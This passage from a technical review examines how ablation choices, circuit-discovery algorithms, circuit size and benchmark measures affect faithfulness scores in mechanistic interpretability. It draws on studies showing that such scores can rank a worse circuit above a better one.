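Nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell which test is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

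The disputed part of this model is the edge from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The only information that the head uses from this edge is the position of each token, and positions are the same for every string. The two kinds of ablation therefore give different answers:

- *Resample ablation* replaces the positions with the positions from another string, which are identical. Nothing changes, so the edge does not belong in the circuit.
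- *Zero ablation* erases the positions, and the model fails. The edge does belong in the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three search algorithms. They treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, but the algorithms searched with resample ablation or an approximation of it. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues treated the resample-ablation circuit as the right answer and changed two of the algorithms to rank edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

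Miller and colleagues conclude from this that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation gives the right circuit if the task includes working out the positions, and resample ablation does if the positions are given. They make the same argument about IOI, where researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the model picks the right name. Some choices do have a right answer, since a circuit made of edges needs a test on edges, and a circuit with token positions needs a test at those positions. For other choices, Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe their procedure exactly and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform, instead of looking for one correct test.

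Mueller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over the random one. Their benchmark therefore pairs every prompt with a fixed corrupted version.

This argument works well for the choice between zero and mean ablation, which correspond to different questions about the model. It works less well for the order of averaging or the number of ABC prompts in a mean. Neither changes what the model has to do, so a researcher can report these choices but can't use the task to justify them.

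### Constant signals and the three IOI criteria

The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In the toy example from Niels and Iván, with node A and the two constant nodes that output −1 and +1, the circuit of all three nodes passes as minimal under zero ablation. Under resample ablation, each constant node keeps its usual value, so removing it changes nothing and node A alone is enough.

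Niels and Iván, who assume zero ablation, show that completeness can also mislead. A circuit of A and the −1 node performs badly, so it is not faithful. It also fails the completeness test, because that test includes the case where the researcher removes nothing, and the incompleteness score in that case is the faithfulness gap. Removing the −1 node makes the circuit complete, even though most people would take a failed completeness test to mean that something is missing.

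Even the level of detail in the graph can change whether a circuit counts as minimal. If a researcher draws the two constant nodes as a single node, its output is always 0 and removing it has no effect, so the full circuit is not minimal. If the researcher splits that node into −1 and +1, both halves look essential, and the same computation counts as minimal. This is surprising because one would expect a more detailed graph to reveal more removable parts.

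### Optimal ablation

The athlete example showed that a substituted signal can mislead the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a mixture of signals that did not occur in training. Deletion removes the information that a component carried about the prompt, and only this effect shows how much that information mattered.

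Their solution is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

*a*\* = the constant *a* that minimises the average loss between the model's output with the component set to *a* and its normal output

For circuits, the loss is the KL divergence. There is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

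They prove that no ablation whose replacement value is independent of the prompt can have a lower loss than *a*\*, the constant with the lowest loss. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses that each possible value would give as a constant, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The proof covers zero ablation, mean ablation over the whole task and resampling from a random prompt, so any loss these methods cause beyond that of *a*\* must be spoofing. It doesn't cover resampling from a matched corrupted prompt, because that replacement still depends on the original prompt.

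For the median component in GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling from a random prompt. The best 1,000-edge circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best 1,000-edge circuits under resampling from matched corrupted prompts.

Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation agrees better with human analysis. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the handmade IOI circuit. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. Li and Janson think the handmade circuit probably contains the important parts, because people built it from a detailed study of the model, and that the other methods underrate it because of spoofing. This is plausible, but it assumes that the handmade circuit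 is right, so optimal ablation can't also be used as independent evidence for that circuit.

Optimal ablation also adds another round of optimisation to the test. The constants can supply anything that stays the same across prompts, such as a general bias towards names. A good score therefore shows only that the circuit can do the task with the best possible constant background, not that it can do so with the background the model normally provides.

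Later studies have treated optimal ablation as one option among several. Mueller and colleagues used it to search for circuits and found it about as good as mean ablation but worse than resampling from matched prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits' distance from the model's behaviour was 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with matched prompts. This comparison favours matched prompts because the benchmark also uses them for its final test. To save computing time, Mueller and colleagues also trained the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson had trained them together. They report that optimal ablation takes too long to run on larger models.

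Zhang and colleagues used optimal ablation for testing and trained a new set of constants for every circuit, which took about 10,000 steps for each IOI circuit. The handmade circuit scored 0.906, lower than its 0.956 under mean ablation. This does not contradict Li and Janson's proof, which concerns the loss that the constants minimise, not the logit difference. Zhang and colleagues' means also varied with the template and token position, while each constant was the same everywhere. Under optimal ablation, the handmade circuit reproduced 10% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 15% under mean ablation and 41% under resample ablation.

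### Justifying one test or running several

Some recent papers follow Miller and colleagues' advice by defending a single ablation. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, substitutes signals from matched corrupted prompts instead of zeros, because zeros leave it unclear whether an edge mattered or the model merely received an unfamiliar input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation but concedes that it is less strict than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of what each part does by swapping in signals that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a node is supposed to detect even numbers, the researcher replaces its signal with one from another even number. In early results, even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

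Even a well-justified test does not show how the circuit would do on other tests, so other papers run several. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and measures how much their effect depends on the replacement used, without assuming that one circuit is right for every ablation. The choice of ablation sometimes makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that disabling the heads and MLP layers in one task's circuit often harms other tasks about as much as that task, and their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks heads by how likely they are to be backups. Its rankings scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under four kinds of ablation, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a simpler method scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

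In other cases, a second ablation exposes a weakness. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, repeated its tests with zero ablation and got more variable scores. One comparison set of heads in a Llama model scored highly on its own, yet disabling it did much less damage than disabling the proposed circuit. According to the paper, zero ablation can raise a score by removing other heads that interfere with the task.

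Whether an effect is detected can also depend on the ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for edges that specialise in rare or common words. Under resample ablation, such edges raised accuracy more on their own kind of word than on others, by 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. Under zero and mean ablation it was not, and the paper concludes that the advantage was probably a product of resampling. The evidence for this is mixed. Zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those three models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but too noisy to be significant.

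## Choosing the discovery method and the circuit's size

Researchers also choose the algorithm that searches for the circuit and how many edges the circuit may keep. Both choices affect the faithfulness score, and researchers often make them by comparing scores. Some algorithms optimise the score, or something very close to it, during the search.

### What each algorithm optimises

The simplest method is activation patching, which applies resample ablation to one edge at a time and measures how much the model's performance changes. This is slow because even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges.

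ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, measures the whole remaining circuit instead of one edge at a time. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Replace the signal on one edge with its corrupted value, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of what remains.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
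4. Repeat for the next edge.

Every decision in ACDC therefore depends on how faithful the current circuit is. But the threshold limits only the faithfulness lost at each step, not the total. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each add 0.005 to the divergence raise it by 0.5.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the results of activation patching for all edges at once. It needs only two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation of gradients that researchers also use in training. If *z* is an edge's signal on the clean prompt and *z′* its signal on the corrupted prompt, then

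estimated rise in loss = (*z′* − *z*) · *g*

The loss is a number that rises as the model does worse, such as the negative logit difference. The gradient *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input, measured on the clean prompt.

EAP's estimate can be misleading because it relies on the slope at one point. Suppose an edge carries a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. As the signal grows from 0, the logit difference rises from 0 to 4 at a rate of 8 per unit of signal, then stays flat. Corrupting the edge therefore lowers the logit difference by 4. But the slope at the clean signal is zero, so EAP estimates that corrupting the edge has no effect.

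Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to solve this problem. It averages the gradient over several points on a straight path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

estimated rise in loss = (*z′* − *z*) · (average of *g* over the points)

With five points in the example, at signals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their average gives an estimated effect of 3.2, much closer to the true value of 4. In a real model, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input vectors at each point, and the model computes all later signals from the blend. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its loss. EAP can't, because the model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, and so is the gradient.

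Mask learning gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, where lower values ablate the edge more fully or more often. Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + λ · (sum of the mask values)

The second term penalizes size, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Edge Pruning is one such method, and Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling (UGS) is another. Mueller and colleagues chose λ for UGS by trying values from 0.01 down to 0.0000001 on a validation set (prompts used for tuning).

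Mask learning targets faithfulness most directly, since it minimises the mismatch itself and optimises over all the edges together. ACDC is nearly as direct, but it can't restore an edge it removed early on. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect separately and never run the circuit during the search, so the researcher learns its score only afterwards. Reinforcement learning can be as direct as mask learning. *MechRL* rewards an agent for cutting edges while keeping faithfulness above a target.

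A direct search is more likely to find a high-scoring circuit, but also more likely to exploit quirks of the test. If the chosen ablation overrates certain circuits, mask learning will move towards them, while EAP will favour them only if its estimates for their individual edges happen to be high. Scores from direct searches therefore call for more caution, but this is no reason to avoid direct searches, since the estimates in an indirect search have errors of their own.

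### Why faithfulness replaced overlap

Researchers used to judge algorithms by how much of a known, handmade circuit they recovered. EAP did well on this test. But Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with the known one and still fail at the task. In the March 2024 preprint of their paper, the smallest EAP circuit to contain 90% of the handmade IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On a task about choosing a later year, the equivalent circuit reached only 51%.

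Overlap weights every component equally, but a single edge can be crucial. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, yet it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think EAP's circuit probably lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

They also ran each task's circuit on other tasks. Node overlap and faithfulness correlated at 0.87, mostly because circuits with almost no overlap failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeeded. Between these extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so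 it can't explain this difference.

These results are a good reason to reject a circuit that resembles a known one but can't do the task. They don't show that the more faithful of two working circuits is the better explanation. Hanna and colleagues themselves warn that a faithful circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit that performed better than those from exact activation patching, and they suspected that the circuit had missed such components.

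The case for EAP-IG rests more on the faithfulness of its circuits than on the accuracy of its estimates. It is meant to estimate the results of activation patching, but its errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges matched the true ranking less closely than EAP's did. Its estimates did correlate better with the true effects, and its ranking matched better on roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues think this is why its circuits are more faithful. Their explanation is plausible, since most edges hardly matter, but they reached it after comparing the errors and the full rankings, neither of which clearly favoured EAP-IG.

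### From a ranking to a circuit

EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching give a list of edges with scores, so researchers need a further rule to extract a circuit. The simplest rule keeps the *n* edges with the highest scores. Some of these may have no connection to the input or the output, in which case they do nothing and researchers remove them. Hanna and colleagues therefore used a greedy rule:

1. Start with only the output node.
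2. Among all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, add the one with the largest score.
3. Add the node at the start of that edge, if it isn't in the circuit yet.
4. Repeat until the circuit has *n* edges.

They preferred this rule because it gave more faithful circuits. Mueller and colleagues mostly kept the top *n* edges and used the greedy rule only where that worked badly.

Researchers must also decide what to do with negative scores, which belong to edges that make the right answer less likely. If they rank edges by absolute score, the circuit will include strong negative edges, such as those of the Negative Name Movers in IOI. Ranking by signed score leaves these edges out and usually gives a circuit that performs better.

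Finally, the researcher chooses *n*. Scoring circuits of many sizes gives a faithfulness curve, which usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. Hanna and colleagues tested sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful.

A common rule is to take the smallest circuit that reaches a set score. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this rule to study how models distinguish living from non-living things. For example, the next word should name a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and something like a storm after "The bridge was flooded by the". Following Hanna and colleagues, they required 85% faithfulness, and they evaluated the circuits on prompts they had not used in the search. Qwen 3 4B reached 85% with 1.74% of its edges, while the other three models needed 7–13%.

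This is ordinary practice, and taking the threshold from earlier work leaves less room to pick a flattering size. But all four circuits score about 85% because the rule stops there, so comparing their scores reveals little about how they differ. The finding is their size, which depends on the threshold. At 75% or 95%, the size gap between Qwen's circuit and the others could be larger or smaller.

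### Two curves that cross

An invented example shows how much the choice of size can matter. Suppose two methods give these faithfulness scores:

| Share of edges kept | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Method A finds a few important edges quickly and then improves slowly. Method B starts badly, overtakes A somewhere between 2% and 5%, and then finds circuits that outperform the model. The winner depends on the rule:

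| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 2% of edges | 0.78 | 0.55 | A |
| Score at 5% of edges | 0.84 | 0.90 | B |
| Smallest circuit to reach 75% | 2% | 5% | A |
| Smallest circuit to reach 85% | 10% | 5% | B |

All four rules are reasonable. A researcher who sees both curves before choosing a rule could pick one that favors whichever method they prefer. A reader who sees only one row of the second table wouldn't know that the curves cross.

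### Scoring the whole curve

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly so that such comparisons would not depend on the choice of cut-off. Its two area measures, described earlier, are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and 1. The benchmark draws the curve by joining the scores at ten circuit sizes with straight lines.

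Over the range in the invented example, method B scores better on CPR (1.06 to A's 0.94), but method A scores better on CMD (0.05 to B's 0.10). The rankings differ because outperforming the model raises B's CPR but also raises its CMD, where lower is better.

The same reversal occurs with real models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions, a version of EAP-IG that ranks nodes instead of edges had the highest CPR (1.87) but a CMD of 0.33. Plain EAP had the lowest CMD (0.09) but a CPR of 1.00.

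A method's training objective also affects which measure suits it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS and EAP-IG both had a CMD of 0.03, but UGS had a CPR of 0.97 and EAP-IG had 1.85. Mueller and colleagues expected UGS to do worse on CPR because it is designed to match the model, not outperform it. They also rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute value for CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD usually come from different circuits.

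Researchers must still choose which measure to emphasise. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding negative components, because including them lowers the circuit's score, and it puts its CMD results in an appendix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD when testing its own method on the benchmark. Both choices are defensible because the two measures serve different goals, but a method's developers can usually see both scores before deciding which goal to emphasise.

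An area also gives some sizes much more weight than others. The ten sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. With straight lines between them, the weights work out as follows:

| Circuit size | Weight in the area |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3.4% |
| 5% and 10% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The circuit with half of the model's edges counts more than fifty times as much toward the area as the circuit with 1%. Researchers mostly want small circuits, yet a method could improve greatly at 1–2% of the edges and hardly change its area. The full model always scores 1, so a method whose other circuits all score zero still has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits have exactly these values on IOI in GPT-2 small.

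A circuit's size depends on how researchers define it. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so that circuits made of nodes can be compared with circuits made of edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a circuit with only that head would be too large for the benchmark's four smallest sizes. Mueller and colleagues therefore let node methods select individual neurons, but these methods still did poorly on most tasks, probably because each node counts as so many edges.

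Scoring the whole curve removes the need to choose a single cut-off, and the benchmark also fixes the prompts and the ablation. Both make methods easier to compare, but neither removes any bias in the test. If resampling from matched prompts overrates certain circuits, it can overrate them at all ten sizes.

One part of the benchmark doesn't rely on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to do IOI with a known circuit, then measured how often each method ranked an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it. A random ranking would score 0.5. EAP-IG, the best method overall on the two area measures, scored 0.71. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, although its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small was about ten times as high as EAP-IG's. These results show that a method's rank on one test may not carry over to the other. They don't prove that CMD ranked the methods wrongly, because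 they come from different models.

### What competitors changed to score higher

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and the organisers scored them on prompts the teams couldn't see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published that November, reports no clear winner, because the best method seemed to depend on the measure.

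In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, and separately used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores. They tuned Edge Pruning with an automated search that minimised CMD minus CPR on the validation set, so they optimised the benchmark's own measures directly. On the private prompts, their best entry found circuits that performed better than EAP-IG's (an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59) but did not match the model more closely (an average CMD of 0.03 for both).

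The third team's method scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. It was among the best methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random circuits. A paper that tested only GPT-2 small would have made the method look much better.

The benchmark's public leaderboard is still open to new entries, and it lists two averages for each method. One is a plain average of the method's scores. The other first passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so that one very high score can't dominate. The two averages can rank methods differently. A method with CPRs of 5 and 0.5 on two tasks has a higher plain average than one with 2 and 1.5 (2.75 against 1.75), but a lower average after the sigmoid (0.81 against 0.85). Many methods also lack results for some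 models and tasks, so their averages may be based on different sets of results.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how they turned them into a circuit. They tried three techniques:

- *Bootstrapping* recalculates each edge's score on resampled sets of prompts and drops edges whose effect isn't consistently positive or negative. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples.
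- *A positive–negative ratio* reserves a minimum share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fills the remaining places by size, whatever the sign.
- *Integer linear programming* finds the connected circuit with the highest possible total edge score, instead of adding edges one by one.

The last technique produced circuits with much higher total edge scores than the greedy rule did, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG's scores differ from the edges' true importance. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, because the technique maximized the total edge score, a proxy for faithfulness, and barely improved faithfulness itself.

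They used the validation set to choose a combination of techniques for each measure, and for CMD they also tuned the ratio separately for each model and task. On the public test set, their choice for CMD beat the greedy rule in four of six cases, by 0.003 at most. Their choice for CPR, integer programming with bootstrapping, also won in four of six. But its lead over the greedy rule was smaller on the test set than on the validation set in all six cases:

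| Model and task | CPR gain, validation | CPR gain, test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5, IOI | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2, IOI | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, science questions | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The average gain fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, because the validation scores helped pick the combination. Chance differences between the two sets probably also contributed, particularly for multiple choice, where each set has only 50 prompts. IOI has 10,000 validation prompts and 1,000 test prompts, so chance in which prompts were sampled is a less likely cause there. But Mueller and colleagues built the two IOI sets from different templates, names and objects, so some of the gain may have been specific to the validation set's sentences.

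## When the score prefers the worse circuit

If selection raised every circuit's score by the same amount, published scores would be too high, but the best circuit would still rank first. A test that ranks circuits in the wrong order is a more serious problem, because a researcher who selects carefully by its score can still end up with the worse circuit. An early and extreme example of a score that doesn't reflect the quality of an explanation comes from text classifiers, where explanations highlight words instead of edges.

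### A model that recognises the test

A text classifier gives a text a label, such as "positive" for a film review. Many explanation methods highlight the words that supposedly led to the label, and researchers score the highlighting by running the classifier on parts of the text. Let f be the classifier's confidence in the label that it gave to the full text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, study two common scores:

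comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(highlighted words alone) − f(full text)

Higher is better for both scores. If the classifier is 70% confident about the full review and 40% confident without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two scores resemble the two main tests of a circuit, which are to remove it from the model and to run it alone.

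A review with most of its words missing looks nothing like an ordinary review. Hsia and colleagues therefore trained a second model to recognise which kind of input it was seeing, and wrapped it around the classifier:

- If the input is a full text, the original classifier answers as usual.
- If it contains only highlighted words, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in the label.
- If it is a text without its highlighted words, the wrapper reports 0% confidence in the label.

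With the wrapper, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on the classifier's attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random. The highlighted words and the predictions on full reviews stayed the same. Random highlighting with the wrapper scored higher than the best of the three real methods did without it (0.38). Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the highlighted words.

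One proposed remedy is to score explanations with a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues defeated this remedy too, without relying on unfamiliar inputs. For each review, they looked up the classifier's label and highlighted ten words typical of that label in general, without looking at how the classifier had reached it. From these words, the separate model recovered the true label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to pass the test.

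Hsia and colleagues altered the model, which circuit researchers normally don't do. The components of GPT-2 small never learned to recognise an ablation. The wrapper shows how poorly a score can track the quality of an explanation when someone sets out to game it, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in honest work. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues measured how often it happens with circuits.

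### Two circuits of the same size

Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, since a larger circuit usually preserves more of the model's behaviour. Four of their 14 tasks involve ordinary language models: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year, predicting the letters of an acronym, and completing Python documentation. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known in advance.

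Each circuit received two measurements:

- *Faithfulness* (F) is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
- *Held-out behaviour* (Q) is the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation. On the year task, it is the share of answers that name a later year.

Let B be the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q. The score misranks the pair if

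Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues did not assume that the handmade or known circuit was better than the ones algorithms found. The handmade documentation circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and several algorithms found circuits that did slightly better. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. Q therefore measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers, which a circuit can do without being the mechanism the model uses.

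### Misranking without a search

To study the score separately from the search, Geng and colleagues took the handmade and known circuits and replaced some of each circuit's edges with edges from outside it (for acronyms, they replaced whole heads). They replaced between one edge and 75% of the circuit, with 30 random versions at each level. This generally damaged the circuits. On IOI, agreement with the model fell from 99% to about 95% after a 5% replacement and to 48% after 75%.

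Under resample ablation, the KL score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks and 0.7–16.3% on InterpBench. These rates are fairly low partly because many of the pairs are easy to rank, such as a circuit with one swapped edge against a circuit missing three-quarters of its edges.

Zero ablation did much worse on some tasks. On the year task, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score was on average 26 percentage points worse. On one InterpBench task, 129 of 180 edited circuits outscored the known circuit, although they matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average. Under resample ablation, no edited circuit that was five or more points worse than the original outscored it on any of the 14 tasks.

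Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. On IOI, 4% of the edited circuits wrongly outscored the handmade circuit under zero ablation, compared with 34% under mean ablation.

### Misranking among discovered circuits

Researchers usually choose between circuits found by an algorithm, not randomly damaged ones. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method called Edge-SP 30 times each on every one of the 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 circuits. They extracted each circuit at the same size as the task's handmade or known circuit, removed duplicates, and compared only circuits from the same method and task.

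The table gives the share of pairs that the KL score misranked on the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in those pairs.

| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
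| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |
| All four | 18.0% (1.4) | 27.6% (2.3) | 41.2% (5.6) |

A coin toss would misrank about 42% of these pairs rather than 50%, because the two circuits had the same Q in about 15% of pairs and ties don't count as misrankings. The zero-ablation score was therefore hardly better than chance at ranking these circuits. The resample score was much better than chance but still misranked nearly one pair in five. On InterpBench the overall misranking rates were lower, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

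The comparison between ablations favours resampling because Q also uses resampling. If Geng and colleagues had measured held-out behaviour under zero ablation, the zero-ablation score would probably have looked better and the resample score worse. The results therefore can't show that resampling ranks the circuits correctly.

### How much a wrong choice costs

Under resample ablation, the average loss was only about 1 to 2 points, and the median was 0.67. Nearly all of these cases come from IOI, the year task and the documentation task, where each circuit gave 300 answers (100 prompts with three different sets of replacement signals). A loss of 0.67 points is therefore two answers. Another hundred prompts could easily reverse such a small difference, so it isn't certain which circuit is better in many of these pairs, and some of the 18% is probably sampling noise.

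Under resampling, the better-scoring circuit was at least five points worse in 36 of the 5,316 pairs, or 0.7%. The figure was 2.6% under mean ablation and 9.5% under zero ablation. Choosing a circuit by its score therefore carries a small risk of a large loss with resampling, but a considerable one with zero ablation.

Misranking rates also depend on how similar the candidates are. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate under resampling, but its circuits averaged 98% agreement on IOI and 99.7% on the year task. When all the candidates have agreement this high, there is little difference for the score to detect, and choosing the wrong circuit does little harm.

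Another reason for misranking is that KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in probability can flip an answer when the model is nearly undecided, while a larger change elsewhere may leave the answer alone. Suppose that two circuits give these probabilities for the right name, with only two names possible:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
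|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Circuit 1 gets the better score, with an average KL divergence of 0.010 compared with 0.072 for circuit 2. But circuit 1 picks the wrong name on the first prompt, while circuit 2 agrees with the model on both. Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking if the pattern held on the held-out prompts. A researcher who wants to explain the model's confidence as well as its choices could reasonably prefer circuit 1.

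### When three scores agree

Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference, which is the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Under resample ablation on the language-model tasks, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs of discovered circuits and probability difference misranked 17.6%, close to the 18.0% for KL divergence.

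Using all three scores together reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. These tasks gave 15,948 comparisons, counting each pair once per ablation. All three scores ranked the better circuit higher in 5,220 and the worse one higher in 1,354, so when they agreed, they were wrong about one time in five. KL divergence alone was wrong about one time in three, excluding ties in Q. In 144 of the cases where all three were wrong, the loss was at least five points.

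The agreement is weak evidence because the three scores are not independent. Geng and colleagues computed them from the same runs, with the same ablated signals. If the ablation puts a good circuit at a disadvantage, it can lower all three scores.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the misranking to what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit receive the ablated signals and may then behave differently than they do in the intact model.

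Suppose a component switches on only when its inputs add up to more than 2. In the intact model, it receives 1.5 from inside the circuit and a constant 1 from outside, so it switches on. Zero ablation removes the outside signal, so the component stays off, even though the circuit includes it and the model relies on it. Another circuit could omit this component, include a less important one that needs no outside input, and get a higher score. Mean ablation would keep the constant 1 and avoid this error, but resample ablation can cause others, as in the athlete example.

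An ablation can make the score prefer the worse circuit without improving either circuit's performance, if it harms the better one more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation partly by arguing that unusual signals should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. This is a good reason to doubt that a randomly chosen circuit would score highly by accident. It gives less protection when a search has chosen the circuit from a vast number of candidates, and none against reversals in which the ablation harms both circuits.

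*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 follow-up to that work, found components that behaved differently in the circuit and in the full model. It trained similar models, in which most weights are zero, and searched for small circuits that do a task well. In one circuit, a node responded to female names when the circuit ran alone, but to male names in the full model. Another circuit lacked the attention pattern the full model used to find the name. It attended equally to every word but still got the right answer, because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

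The follow-up also found that removing components can amplify the rest. Before the model computes its logits, a step called layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size. With most components disabled, the stream is smaller, so this step enlarges whatever remains. A few components that each contribute a little towards the right answer can then have as much effect as many did before. When the follow-up fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the search needed much larger circuits to do equally well.

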